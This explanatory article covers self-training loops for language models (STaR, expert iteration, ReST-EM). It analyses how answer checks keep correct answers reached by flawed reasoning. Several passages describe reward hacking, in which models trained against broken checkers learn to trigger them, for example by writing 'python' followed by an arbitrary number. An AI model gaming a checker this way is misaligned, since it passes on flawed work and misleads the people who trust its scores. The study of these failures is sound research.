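# Training language models on their own successes: what controlled experiments show about flawed reasoning and repeated rounds

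## How a model is trained on its own successes

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. After this pre-training, developers usually train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, a step called fine-tuning. People can write those examples, which is slow and expensive, or the model can produce them itself. To get examples from the model, the developer has it attempt thousands of problems with known answers, keeps the attempts that reached the right answer, fine-tunes the model on them, and repeats the process with the improved model. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, describes a closed loop in which each round builds on the results of earlier ones.

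A model can reach a right answer by bad reasoning, and the loop then adds that reasoning to the training set along with the answer.

### One problem, four attempts

Each round starts by sampling attempts at a problem from the model. At every position, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and drawing at random from those probabilities can give a different attempt each time. A setting called temperature controls how often less probable tokens are drawn. Each attempt consists of a rationale (the written steps) followed by a final answer. An answer check compares the final answer with the stored one and ignores the steps. Fine-tuning on the attempts that pass makes the model more likely to write similar text, and the fine-tuned model produces the attempts for the next round.

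In an invented problem, Sam buys 2 tickets at $2 each and a drink for $3, and pays with a $10 note. How much change does he get? The stored answer is 3, and the model makes four attempts.

| Attempt | Rationale | Final answer | Answer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tickets cost 2 × 2 = 4. With the drink, 4 + 3 = 7. Change is 10 − 7 = 3. | 3 | keeps it |
| B | Tickets cost 2 × 2 = 4. Change is 10 − 4 = 6. | 6 | drops it |
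| C | Add the number of tickets to the price: 2 + 2 = 4. With the drink, 4 + 3 = 7. Change is 10 − 7 = 3. | 3 | keeps it |
| D | Tickets cost 2 × 2 = 4. With the drink, 4 + 3 = 7. Change is 10 − 7 = 4. | 4 | drops it |

Attempt C is a false positive because it passes the answer check although its reasoning is flawed. Adding the number of tickets to the price happens to work for two tickets at two dollars, but for five tickets at two dollars it gives 7 instead of 10. Attempt D uses the right method but gets the last subtraction wrong, so the model learns nothing from it. C was one of four attempts and is now half of what the model trains on for this problem, where it counts as much as A.

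Answer checks can also reject correct solutions. This happens with the checkers in *Generative Verifiers* (2024), which compare strings or use a symbolic algebra library. A crude enough comparison might reject an attempt that ended in "three dollars" if the reference answer is "3". These rejections shrink the training set but don't add bad reasoning to it.

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), which introduced the mathematics model Minerva, reports an early hand count of correct answers reached through flawed reasoning. Researchers read the 62-billion-parameter model's answers to 100 problems from MATH, a collection of middle- and high-school mathematics problems, with 20 problems at each of five difficulty levels. They estimated that 8 percent of the answers with a correct final result rested on incomplete or incorrect reasoning. The figure was under 5 percent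 at the easiest level and 30 percent at the hardest. The 30 percent figure is rough because it covers only the correct answers to 20 problems. But a higher rate on harder problems makes sense, because when sound solutions are rare, lucky ones make up more of the correct answers.

### From board games to word problems

Before this loop was used on language models, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) introduced it as "expert iteration" in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. They applied it to Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. Their system combined an "apprentice", a neural network that picks moves quickly, with an "expert", a slower tree search that simulates thousands of continuations (10,000 per move in most of their tests) and favours the moves that tend to lead to wins. In each round, the apprentice plays games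 against itself, the expert finds better moves for positions from those games, and a new apprentice learns to imitate the expert. The new apprentice then steers the next search towards promising moves, which makes the expert stronger too.

The trained apprentice's guidance makes the search much stronger. A search with this guidance won 97 percent of its games against the same search without it, while doubling the simulations of the unguided search gave a win rate of only 56 percent. The final program won 75.3 percent of its games against MoHex 1.0, a version of the program that had dominated computer Hex tournaments, when both ran 10,000 iterations per move. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo Zero, uses the same idea, developed independently.

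Broadly, expert iteration is any loop that produces better outputs by search or selection, trains the model to imitate them, and repeats. Work on language models mostly uses selection. *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner; Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses an answer check instead of the tree search that Anthony and his co-authors used. The model sees a handful of worked examples, writes one rationale and answer for each training problem, and trains on the rationales that led to the stored answer.

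Checking only the final answer takes far less compute than search, but it does not evaluate the individual steps. In Hex, the expert examines each position separately, so every move that the apprentice imitates is supported by its own evidence. Zelikman and colleagues explicitly assume that a rationale that ends in the right answer is better than one that ends in a wrong answer. That is probably true on average, but it is false for C and D above.

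They also show that the loop approximates reinforcement learning, in which training makes rewarded outputs more likely. The direction in which the weights move is

$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i)\,\nabla \log p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{r}_i \mid x_i)\,\big]$$

Here $x_i$ is a problem, $y_i$ is its stored answer, and $\hat{r}_i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ are the rationale and answer that the model wrote. The term $\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i)$ is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 otherwise. The rationale $\hat{r}_i$ appears only in the second factor, which training increases. So whether an attempt counts depends only on its answer, and if it counts, training makes the whole rationale more likely, including any bad steps.

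A loop of this kind stalls on problems that the model never solves, because they contribute no training examples. STaR addresses this with rationalization, in which the model is shown the right answer, writes a rationale that leads to it, and is trained on that rationale with the hint removed. The risk is that a model given the answer can write a rationale that reaches it without justifying it. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (2026) reports this problem in a STaR-style loop, where the model wrote rationales to the effect that the answer was correct because it had been provided. The developers had to write a more detailed prompt and add a second model as judge to filter these out.

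Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tested a single round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. This method draws many attempts per problem, keeps those that pass a check, and fine-tunes on them. They used GSM8K, the grade-school word problems from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). A model already fine-tuned on human solutions generated up to 100 attempts per problem. The filter dropped attempts with wrong answers or wrong calculations, so it was slightly stricter than a check of the answer alone. It then kept one attempt for each distinct list of equations. The researchers fine-tuned the pre-trained model on these attempts and the human solutions. For LLaMA-7B, a small open model from Meta, accuracy rose from 35.9 to 41.7 percent.

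Attempt C would pass this filter, because 2 + 2 is 4. Removing duplicates could also give C's equations a larger share of the final set. If 50 of the 100 attempts used A's equations and only one used C's, the final set would hold one copy of each. It is unclear whether this happens often enough to matter, but three of the four models in the comparison were more accurate with duplicates removed.

Google DeepMind developed two more methods of this kind. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, worked on translation, where no single answer is right. They replaced the answer check with a reward model (a model trained to score attempts) and raised the score an attempt needed to stay in the training set from one fine-tuning step to the next. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, adapted the method to mathematics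 and programming problems, where answers can again be checked as right or wrong, and called the result ReST-EM. They left out rationalization because it produced substantially more false positives in their preliminary experiments.

The terms have since become less distinct. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) call the training loop in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* both expert iteration and rejection-sampling fine-tuning in the same sentence. Their loop is fairly typical of current small-scale versions. The model attempts each task eight times, tasks it always fails or always solves are dropped, and each round continues training the model from the previous round.

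### Where the versions differ

| Version | What selects the training examples | Attempts per problem | Rounds | Each round trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthony and colleagues | tree search | one searched move per position | three in the basic version | a fresh network |
| STaR | answer check | one, plus one with the answer as a hint if the first fails | until accuracy levels off | the original model |
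| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | answer check and arithmetic check | up to 100 | one | the original model |
| ReST | reward model with a rising threshold | many | one or two | the previous round's model |
| ReST-EM | right-or-wrong check | many | a few | the original model |
| Chauhan and colleagues | match with an answer key | eight | three, in some runs six | the previous round's model |

The number of attempts matters because extra samples include more solutions that the model rarely writes. For some problems, Minerva produced exactly one correct answer in 256 attempts, and the majority of its attempts agreed on a different answer. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* reports a false-positive rate of 30 percent among those lone successes. A developer who samples heavily to solve hard problems collects more of these lone successes. Zelikman and colleagues took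 only the model's most probable attempt because higher temperatures produced more correct answers with wrong reasoning.

Starting each round from the original model partly protects against accumulating errors. Singh and colleagues did this to limit overfitting and found that it preserved performance on other tasks better than continuing from the previous model. Restarting discards the last round's weights, but the last round's model wrote the new training set. If that model had picked up the habit in attempt C, the habit can return through its rationales. A loop that continues from the previous model passes errors along through both the weights and the training set.

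### A laboratory version of training on deployment records

Companies that run language models as products collect records of what the models did, and some of those records show a visible success, such as code that ran or a draft the user accepted. Training the next model on these records creates the same kind of loop. Something outside the model determines what counts as success, only the successes are kept, and the model's outputs become part of the next model's training data.

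In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) point out that web text used to train GPT-3.5 already included GPT-3 outputs that users had selected and shared. They simulated this process with a small open model, Qwen3 4B, on 1,000 tasks in each of three planning domains, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. A plan-checking program selected valid plans in place of users. Each new training set drew on the valid plans from all generations so far, with at most one per task and the shortest preferred. After five generations, the model solved 196 percent more tasks in two domains and 401 percent more in the third.

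Those gains need qualifying because the researchers tested each generation on the same tasks whose solved attempts it had trained on, and because their checker is stricter than most users are. It accepts a plan only if the actions lead from the start to the goal. The reasoning written before the plan could still be faulty, but the plan can't be right by luck in the way that a single number can.

The theoretical result from Corrêa and colleagues applies more directly to training on what users kept. Fine-tuning on valid attempts alone moves the weights in the same direction as REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with a reward of 1 for valid attempts and 0 for invalid ones. Training on what users kept is therefore reinforcement learning with an implicit reward. Corrêa and colleagues warn that biases in the selection might accumulate over generations, but they did not measure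 this in the planning experiments.

Flawed reasoning behind correct answers would be hard to measure in deployment records, because they often have no stored answer and a user who accepts a draft may not have checked it. In the laboratory loop, researchers have the true answer to every problem and can read the rationales and count the bad steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) separates final-answer error, the share of wrong answers, from trace error, which covers mistakes in the steps behind correct answers. A model's final-answer error can fall while its trace error stays the same or rises. An accuracy score would not reveal this, because it counts a correct answer as a success even when the steps behind it are flawed.

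With both measurements, researchers can ask two questions about any version of the loop. The first is whether training increases the share of the model's correct answers that rest on flawed reasoning (false positives). The second is whether errors grow with the number of rounds, or whether most of the change, good or bad, comes in the first round or two.

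## How an answer check changes the share of flawed reasoning

An answer check doesn't test the reasoning, but it usually lowers the share of flawed rationales in the training data, because they reach the right answer less often than sound ones do. A short calculation gives the size of the change for a single round.

Suppose that a share $s$ of the rationales a model writes for a problem use a sound method, and the remaining $1-s$ use a flawed one. Sound rationales reach the right answer with probability $a$, which is usually below 1 because the model can slip, as in attempt D. Flawed rationales reach it with probability $g$, as attempt C did. So a share $sa$ of all attempts is sound and passes, and a share $(1-s)g$ is flawed and passes. The sound share among the kept attempts is

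$$s' = \frac{sa}{sa + (1-s)g}$$

The same relation is simpler in odds (the sound share divided by the flawed share):

$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{a}{g}$$

If the fine-tuned model produces each kind of rationale in exactly the same proportion as the kept attempts, then $s'$ is also the share of its attempts that are sound. Each round then multiplies the odds that an attempt is sound by $a/g$.

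### Guesses and shortcuts

The table applies the formula to three hypothetical cases. In each case, sound rationales reach the right answer 90 percent of the time.

| How flawed rationales get the answer | $g$ | Sound at start | After 1 round | After 2 | After 10 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess among five options | 0.2 | 60% | 87% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Guess on a yes/no question | 0.5 | 60% | 73% | 83% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
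| Shortcut that passes more often than sound work | 0.98 | 95% | 95% | 94% | 89% | 60% |

In the first two cases, the check reduces the share of flawed reasoning, though more slowly when guessing is easier. In the third case, the share grows from 5 percent to about 11 percent after 10 rounds and 40 percent after 30. The shortcut in this case could be a cue in a question's wording that gives the answer away, so a model relying on it avoids a long calculation in which it might make a mistake.

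Measuring accuracy would not reveal this. The model's accuracy is $sa + (1-s)g$, and in the shortcut case it rises from 90.4 to 93.2 percent over those 30 rounds. Under exact imitation, accuracy can't fall from one round to the next, because the kind of rationale that passes more often gains share.

The chance $g$ that flawed reasoning still reaches the right answer varies a lot between real tasks. Zelikman and colleagues trained on commonsense questions with five options, where a guess is right about 20 percent of the time. Simple heuristics, such as picking an option close in meaning to the question, raise that to about 30 percent without any reasoning. In their column-addition task, a mistake in the working almost always led to a wrong sum, so $g$ was close to zero. They describe yes/no questions as a weak point of the method because many poor rationales pass the answer check, and they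 leave open how to filter out those rationales.

The formula also suggests why Singh and colleagues saw more false positives with rationalization. A model given the answer can put it at the end of any rationale, sound or not. Both $a$ and $g$ then approach 1, so the check removes almost no rationales.

### The same loop as reinforcement learning

The link to reinforcement learning comes from the pass rate, which is the expected reward if a right answer earns 1 and any other answer earns 0. For a problem $x$ with stored answer $y^*$, it is

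$$J(\theta) = \sum_{r,\,y} p_\theta(r, y \mid x)\,\mathbb{1}(y = y^*)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and the sum runs over every rationale $r$ and answer $y$ that the model could write. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, the gradient of $J$ is the average of $\mathbb{1}(y = y^*)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(r, y \mid x)$ over the model's own attempts, which is the STaR formula given earlier, for a single problem. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this a policy gradient. A developer can estimate it by sampling, and fine-tuning on the passing attempts moves the weights in the estimated direction.

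Zelikman and colleagues give two reasons why the match is approximate. STaR takes the model's most probable attempt instead of a random one, and it makes many updates on one batch of attempts, so all updates after the first use attempts from a slightly older version of the model.

To see what the gradient does to soundness, imagine a model with a single adjustable number $z$ that sets the sound share through $s = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The pass rate is $g + s(a-g)$, and its slope is

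$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = (a-g)\,s\,(1-s)$$

So an update makes sound reasoning more common if $a$ is larger than $g$ and less common if $a$ is smaller. The odds formula gives the same condition.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a similar rule for GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm that scores each attempt against the average of a group of attempts at the same problem. They consider a checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. If $p$ is the share of wrong answers, their model gives

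$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J_Y}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the reward, and $J_Y$, known as Youden's index, is the rate at which the checker accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. The share of wrong answers falls toward zero if $J_Y$ is positive, rises toward one if it is negative, and stays the same on average if it is zero. When the researchers corrupted the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python, its accuracy on new problems rose when $J_Y$ was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted.

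Their theory is about wrong answers, but it also applies to flawed reasoning. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that if the designer wants valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive. The acceptance rates are then $a$ for valid reasoning and $g$ for flawed reasoning, and Youden's index is $a-g$. The Python experiment supports the algebra but does not measure how large $a$ and $g$ are for real reasoning.

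### The expectation-maximization reading

Singh and colleagues derive ReST-EM from expectation-maximization, an older statistical method that alternates between two steps. Let $O=1$ mean that an attempt succeeds. The aim is to raise the log of the pass rate, $\log p_\theta(O=1 \mid x)$, but computing it directly would require a sum over every possible output. For any distribution $q$ over outputs $y$ (rationale and answer together), however, there is a lower bound:

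$$\log p_\theta(O=1 \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(O=1 \mid x, y)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p_\theta\big)$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ is from the model's own distribution. With a 0/1 reward, the first term is minus infinity if $q$ gives any probability to a failing attempt, so $q$ must include only passing attempts.

The expectation step holds the model fixed and finds the best $q$:

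$$q(y \mid x) \propto r(x,y)\,p_{\theta_t}(y \mid x)$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\theta_t$ are the current weights. This is the model's own distribution with the failing attempts removed and the rest scaled up to fill the gap. Developers get samples from it by drawing attempts and discarding the failures. The maximization step then holds $q$ fixed and moves the model towards it, which is ordinary fine-tuning on the kept attempts. Unlike standard reinforcement learning, which keeps drawing fresh attempts as the model changes, the method uses one fixed model to produce all the attempts for a round.

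Splitting $q$ into sound and flawed attempts gives the formula for $s'$ again. If developers could carry out both steps exactly, the bound would never fall from one round to the next. But it is a bound on the pass rate and does not take soundness into account, so the guarantee also holds for the shortcut in the table.

### Where the simple model breaks

The formula uses one fixed $g$ for all flawed rationales. But $g$ is an average over many kinds of flaw, and the kinds that pass the check most often make up a growing share of the flawed rationales. Suppose a model starts with 60 percent sound rationales, 39.9 percent guesses that pass 20 percent of the time, and 0.1 percent that use the 98-percent shortcut. The flawed share falls from 40 percent to about 0.3 percent by round five, as the guesses disappear. Then the shortcut spreads, and the flawed share reaches about 10 percent by round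 50 and half by round 75. These numbers are again invented, but they show that an experiment could find steady improvement over three to six rounds and stop too early to detect the reversal.

Reinforcement learning can raise $g$ much faster than that. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums of decimal numbers with deliberately broken checkers. One checker also accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose to nearly 1 by about step 50, after which almost every attempt earned the reward and training stalled. Another checker accepted any output that contained the word "python". The models learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number, and their accuracy fell to near zero. The researchers also found that such a collapse can happen even when the initial rate of false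 positives is very low, so measuring $g$ before training would not have been enough to predict it.

$s$ also differs from one problem to the next. If the model has no sound way to solve a problem, $s$ is 0 there, so the odds of sound reasoning are zero and stay zero when multiplied by $a/g$. If the model guesses a hundred times at a five-option question of this kind, the check keeps about 20 attempts, all of them flawed. The model can improve on that question only through what it learns from other questions.

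False positives cluster by problem in at least one real training set. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on 250 short Python tasks from MBPP, a programming benchmark with about three tests per task, and used about 100 extra tests to identify wrong programs that had passed the original ones. Before training, Zhang flagged the tasks whose original tests had let wrong programs through.

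 In those tasks, false positives made up a share of the model's attempts 43.8 percentage points higher than in the clean ones.

The overall rate of false positives did not grow over 400 training steps in any of the three model families that Zhang tested. The odds formula may explain why. A wrong program that passes a fixed set of tests will pass every time, as a correct program does, so $a$ and $g$ are the same for both and the ratio between them does not change. But these models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the errors were in the programs, not in the reasoning behind them.

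Pooling the kept attempts from many problems can hide these differences. Take an easy problem with 90 percent sound rationales and a hard one with 10 percent, with $a = 0.9$ and $g = 0.2$ on both, and draw 100 attempts at each:

| Problem | Sound attempts kept | Flawed attempts kept | Sound share of kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 81 | 2 | 98% |
| Hard | 9 | 18 | 33% |
| Pooled | 90 | 20 | 82% |

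The pooled set has a low share of flawed reasoning mainly because the easy problem supplies three quarters of the solutions. Singh and colleagues counter this imbalance by keeping at most 10 solutions per problem. In the example, a cap of 10 would give both problems equal weight but raise the flawed share from 18 to about 35 percent. A developer who wants the model to learn from hard problems has to accept more flawed reasoning, unless something other than the answer check removes it.

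Sampling more attempts also adds rare lucky successes to the training set, like some of Minerva's lone correct answers. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies the same kind of calculation to a related method that trains on pairs of passing and failing attempts. In theory, drawing more attempts raises the chance that a rare false positive enters the training set, without changing the chance that any given passing attempt is a false positive. If the model can only reach the right answer by a fluke that works once in 100 attempts, the training set will include that fluke 1 percent of the time with one attempt and 63 percent of the time with 100.

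Finally, some features of a rationale have no effect on whether it passes. For these, $a/g$ is 1, so the check doesn't systematically change how common they are, but chance can. If half of a model's rationales use a certain style and the developer keeps 1,000 of them, the share in the next training set will typically differ from half by about 1.6 percentage points, and later rounds don't tend to reverse the change. When Zelikman and colleagues left the original worked examples out of the prompt, later rationales grew less and less like those examples, although it is unclear how much of this was due to chance.

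Differences in style may not matter much, but a wrong step can also have no effect on whether the final answer is right. If a model writes a wrong intermediate result and then ignores it, the answer is as likely to be right as if that result had been correct, so an answer check doesn't tend to remove the error.

### What RL-STaR proves about wrong steps

Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *RL-STaR*, prove that under certain assumptions the loop eliminates wrong steps, even though some enter the training data. They model a rationale as a chain of $N$ steps, each with $M$ possible results, one of which is correct. They leave out rationalization and assume that training reproduces the kept data exactly. They also assume that each step depends only on the one before it (the Markov property), so the model can't look back at the question.

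The starting model is a mixture of a perfect reasoner and a random guesser. At each step, it picks the correct result with probability

$$\frac{1+(M-1)\delta}{M}$$

and each wrong result with probability $(1-\delta)/M$. So $\delta = 0$ means random guessing, and the model approaches perfect reasoning as $\delta$ approaches 1.

The main theorem is that if $\delta$ starts above zero at every step, it rises in every round and approaches 1, and the probability that a kept rationale contains a wrong step goes to zero. The loop can also recover if the model guesses at exactly one step. If the model guesses at two or more steps, nothing improves, because a correct final answer then carries no information about whether any single step was correct.

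Their smallest case has two steps with two possible results each. A wrong first step can lead to the right answer only if a second mistake cancels it. Suppose the model gets each step right 60 percent of the time ($\delta = 0.2$). Both steps are right in 36 percent of attempts and both are wrong in 16 percent, so the check keeps 52 percent of attempts, and 31 percent of those are flawed. That flawed share falls to 16 percent after one round of training, 4 percent after two, and about 0.2 percent after three.

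This is faster than the odds formula would give with a fixed $g$. A flawed first step passes only if the model makes a second random mistake, and such mistakes become rarer as training improves the model. So $g$ falls from 0.4 to 0.31 after one round, while $a$ rises from 0.6 to 0.69. In the broken-checker experiments, by contrast, $g$ rose because the models could learn to trigger the checker's error.

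Chang and colleagues tested the theory on three small language models, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Phi-3-mini, with tasks such as converting decimal numbers to binary. The share of flawed rationales in the training data fell from round to round. Accuracy rose faster than predicted because the models put extra probability on the most common steps in the data rather than imitating it exactly. This helped because the correct step was always the most common one. On the hard problem in the table above, where two thirds of the kept attempts are flawed, the same tendency would make the models more likely to repeat the flaw.

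These experiments don't test the Markov assumption, because the researchers restricted the models so that each step could depend only on the previous one. Ordinary language models can read the question and everything they have written so far. Chang and colleagues show that without the assumption their result can fail completely. Every rationale in the first training set, flawed or not, ends in the right answer, so a model that can read the question and imitates this data exactly will learn to give the right answer whether or not the intermediate step is correct. Then $a$ and $g$ are both 1, the check removes nothing, and the flawed rationales keep the same share in every later round. In the two-step example, such a model would answer every training question correctly after one round, but 31 percent of its rationales would contain a wrong step from then on.

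They defend the assumption by arguing that real models rely mostly on the last few steps to write the next one, and so come close to having the Markov property. That seems reasonable for long calculations in which each line replaces the one before. It is less convincing for a short word problem like Sam's, where the question is only a few lines above the answer and the model could write a wrong step, then work out the change directly from the question.

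## STaR: learning from rationales that reached the right answer

In their 2022 experiments, Zelikman and colleagues ran their loop on addition, multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and grade-school word problems. Bad reasoning reaches the right answer much less often in addition than in multiple-choice questions, so the experiments offer a natural comparison. The comparison is messy, though, because the tasks differ in many other ways too.

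### The algorithm

STaR needs a pre-trained model $M$, a set of problems with stored answers, and about ten worked examples with rationales. The first round uses $M$ itself, and round $n$ uses the model from the round before, $M_{n-1}$. Each round has five steps:

1. $M_{n-1}$ reads the worked examples and a problem, then writes a rationale and an answer. It does this for every problem.
2. $M_{n-1}$ reads each problem again with the right answer marked, and writes a second rationale and answer.
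3. The answer check keeps the first attempt wherever its answer was right. These attempts form the set $D_n$.
4. Where the first attempt failed, the check keeps the second one if it ends in the right answer. These form the set $D_n^{\mathrm{rat}}$, and the researchers delete the hint from them.
5. Fine-tuning the original model $M$ on both sets produces $M_n$.

The loop stops when accuracy levels off. Steps 2 and 4 are rationalization, and the researchers also ran STaR without them. Because of the deletion in step 4, a training example looks as if the model had solved the problem unaided. (A later experiment on reward hacking also trains on outputs with part of the prompt removed.)

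The researchers used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, because its weights and training code were public and it could write passable rationales. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, couldn't begin to improve through the loop even on addition. A model has to score above chance in the first round, because the loop can't improve one that is only guessing.

Fine-tuning ran for 40 steps in the first round and usually for 20 percent more in each later round. For the word problems, the researchers capped the number of steps at about 7,900, reached in round 30. Each step used eight stretches of text, and by then the training set held solutions to only about a quarter of the 7,473 problems, so the model probably went over each solution dozens of times. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023), which compares STaR with a different training method, reports that the model effectively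 memorized a fixed set of rationales and neglected the questions for which it had no good one. If so, a memorized false positive could return round after round, even though training restarts from the original weights.

Later evidence also goes against restarting, at least for accuracy. In *AdaSTaR*, Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025) reran STaR and several variants on six datasets, mostly with 3-billion-parameter models. Average accuracy across their experiments was 73.6 percent when each round of STaR restarted from the original model and 79.0 percent when it continued from the previous round's model. This comparison doesn't show which version passes on more flawed reasoning.

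### Results on the three tasks

The addition problems had two numbers of up to five digits. GPT-J worked in a "scratchpad", writing one line for each pair of digits and noting the carry. For 624 + 259, it adds 4 and 9, writes 3 and carries 1, then moves one column to the left. With worked examples but no training, it got less than 1 percent of two-digit sums right. One round with rationalization raised this to 32 percent.

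After 16 rounds, overall accuracy on addition was 89.5 percent, compared with 76.3 percent for a model trained on 10,000 sums without scratchpads. With rationalization, the model could learn sums of several lengths at once, whereas without it the model did poorly on each length until it had mostly mastered the next shorter one.

The researchers then added longer sums to the training, and the model solved many 9- and 10-digit sums, which it had never seen in training. Memorized answers can't explain this, so it is good evidence that the loop taught a working procedure. Training became less stable after the change, and the researchers couldn't say why.

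The STaR paper used CommonsenseQA, a set of crowdsourced questions with five options each, for everyday knowledge and GSM8K for word problems. All scores below are for GPT-J.

| Training | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None; prompt shows worked examples without rationales | 20.9% | 3.0% |
| None; prompt shows worked examples with rationales | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
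| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, the best STaR result nearly matched the 73.0 percent that GPT-3, a model 30 times larger, reached after fine-tuning on answers alone. The 20.9 percent in the first row is about what random guessing gives, so it is unclear how many lucky guesses went into the training data.

A rough calculation can estimate the share of rationales that are lucky guesses. Suppose that the model either reasons its way to the right answer or picks an option at random, and that it starts with 36.6 percent accuracy on the training questions. It would then reason correctly on about 21 percent of the questions and guess right on another 16 percent, so about 43 percent of the rationales in the first training set would be lucky guesses. By the end of the run without rationalization, the model answered 69.7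 percent of the training questions correctly, which puts the share of lucky guesses at 11 percent. If simple heuristics raise the chance of a lucky guess from 20 to 30 percent, the shares become 74 percent at the start and 19 percent at the end. These are estimates, not measurements, and the decline is partly a result of assuming that every gain in accuracy is a gain in sound reasoning.

The loop raised accuracy even when answers could be guessed. Compared with training on answers alone, STaR with rationalization gained 12.5 points on CommonsenseQA, close to the 13 points that STaR gained on addition. This fits the odds formula, in which sound reasoning still becomes more common relative to guesses that pass a fifth of the time. The gain on GSM8K was only about 5 points, but GPT-J could hardly solve those problems at the start, so this result is weak evidence about guessing.

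### Flawed rationales that passed the check

Zelikman and colleagues list several kinds of bad rationale that came with correct final answers on CommonsenseQA. In one question, a squirrel runs up to its home, and the model had to say where a small dog was likely to be barking. It chose "tree", and its whole argument was "Squirrels are not small dogs", which is true but irrelevant to the answer.

More often, the model restated the question as a requirement and simply wrote that its answer met it. When asked what someone might get from learning about science, it wrote that learning about science would increase knowledge, and chose "increased knowledge". In rare cases it gave no reason.

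The habit of restating the question may come from the prompt. In one of its worked examples, the question is what people use to absorb extra ink from a fountain pen. The rationale is that the answer must absorb ink and blotters absorb liquids, so the answer is a blotter. This has nearly the same form as the science rationale, with slightly more content. So the loop may not have created the flaw, but checking the answers could not remove it.

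When the model solved a GSM8K problem in far fewer calculation steps than the human solution, it had typically made mistakes and reached the right number by accident. A few of these solutions were real shortcuts. In one problem, a delivery man drops off half of each kind of drink from a van with 180 bottles. The human solution works through each kind separately, while the model halved 180.

In every round, between 53 and 57 percent of solutions had the same number of steps as the human solution. This share would probably have fallen if short, accidental solutions had spread widely. But this is a weak test, because a solution can have the right number of steps and still get them wrong. For example, attempt C, which added the number of tickets to their price, has as many steps as the correct attempt A.

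Sampling at higher temperatures, such as 0.5 and 0.7, produced many more correct answers with incorrect reasoning. More varied attempts give the model more chances to solve a hard problem without rationalization, but the resulting models were worse than those from STaR without rationalization. The harm was clearest on addition problems, where the scratchpads degenerated into meaningless text and the model stopped improving.

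This seems odd, because a wrong scratchpad almost never led to the right sum. The model probably learned to bypass the scratchpad. The model trained without scratchpads got 76.3 percent of sums right, so GPT-J could learn to add without written working. Once it can do that, checking the answer no longer filters out wrong working, which is the failure Chang and colleagues describe for a model that can look back at the question. High temperature doesn't always do this much damage, though. Koh and colleagues sampled at 1.0 and still saw large gains in accuracy on most of their datasets.

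The yes/no tasks that Zelikman and colleagues warn about should be the worst case for STaR. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) tests the method on logic problems with easily guessed answers. Training on every rationale that reached the right answer gave no meaningful improvement. When the researchers used a tool that restricts the model's formal steps to valid deductions, accuracy rose from 72 to 80 percent after one round. But even with the tool, the model sometimes made a few valid steps and then guessed, and the answer check kept those attempts when the guess was right.

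The rerun by Koh and colleagues shows that a yes/no format doesn't always prevent the loop from raising accuracy. On CLadder, a dataset of yes/no questions about cause and effect, standard STaR reached 53.4 percent, barely better than chance, but the version that continued from the previous round's model reached 94.2 percent. These scores don't show whether the rationales behind the answers were sound. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a paper on a medical model trained by reinforcement learning, describes false positives on multiple-choice questions as a significant limitation of the work.

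### What raters thought of the rationales

The only direct evidence on rationale quality from the STaR experiments is a small ranking study. It used 50 CommonsenseQA questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before training and after STaR without rationalization. Each question had three rationales: one from the original model, one from the STaR model and one written by a human. Twenty crowdworkers each ranked the rationales for 10 questions by how well they justified the answer. They were 30 percent more likely to rank the STaR model's rationale above the original model's than the reverse (p = .039).

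This is a modest effect. Twenty people judged 10 questions each, so a ratio of 1.3 to 1 means that they preferred STaR's rationale in about 113 of 200 comparisons. The reported p-value is roughly what a one-sided test would give for that result if the choices were independent. They weren't, because each person made 10 of them and the same questions came up repeatedly, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

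It is also unclear what the raters were rewarding. About a quarter of the untrained model's 50 rationales restate the question and give the answer without a supporting sentence, while only one of STaR's does. Asked where people go to learn, the untrained model just named universities, while the STaR model first said that universities are places where people go to learn. A rater might well prefer the second version even though the extra sentence adds almost no argument.

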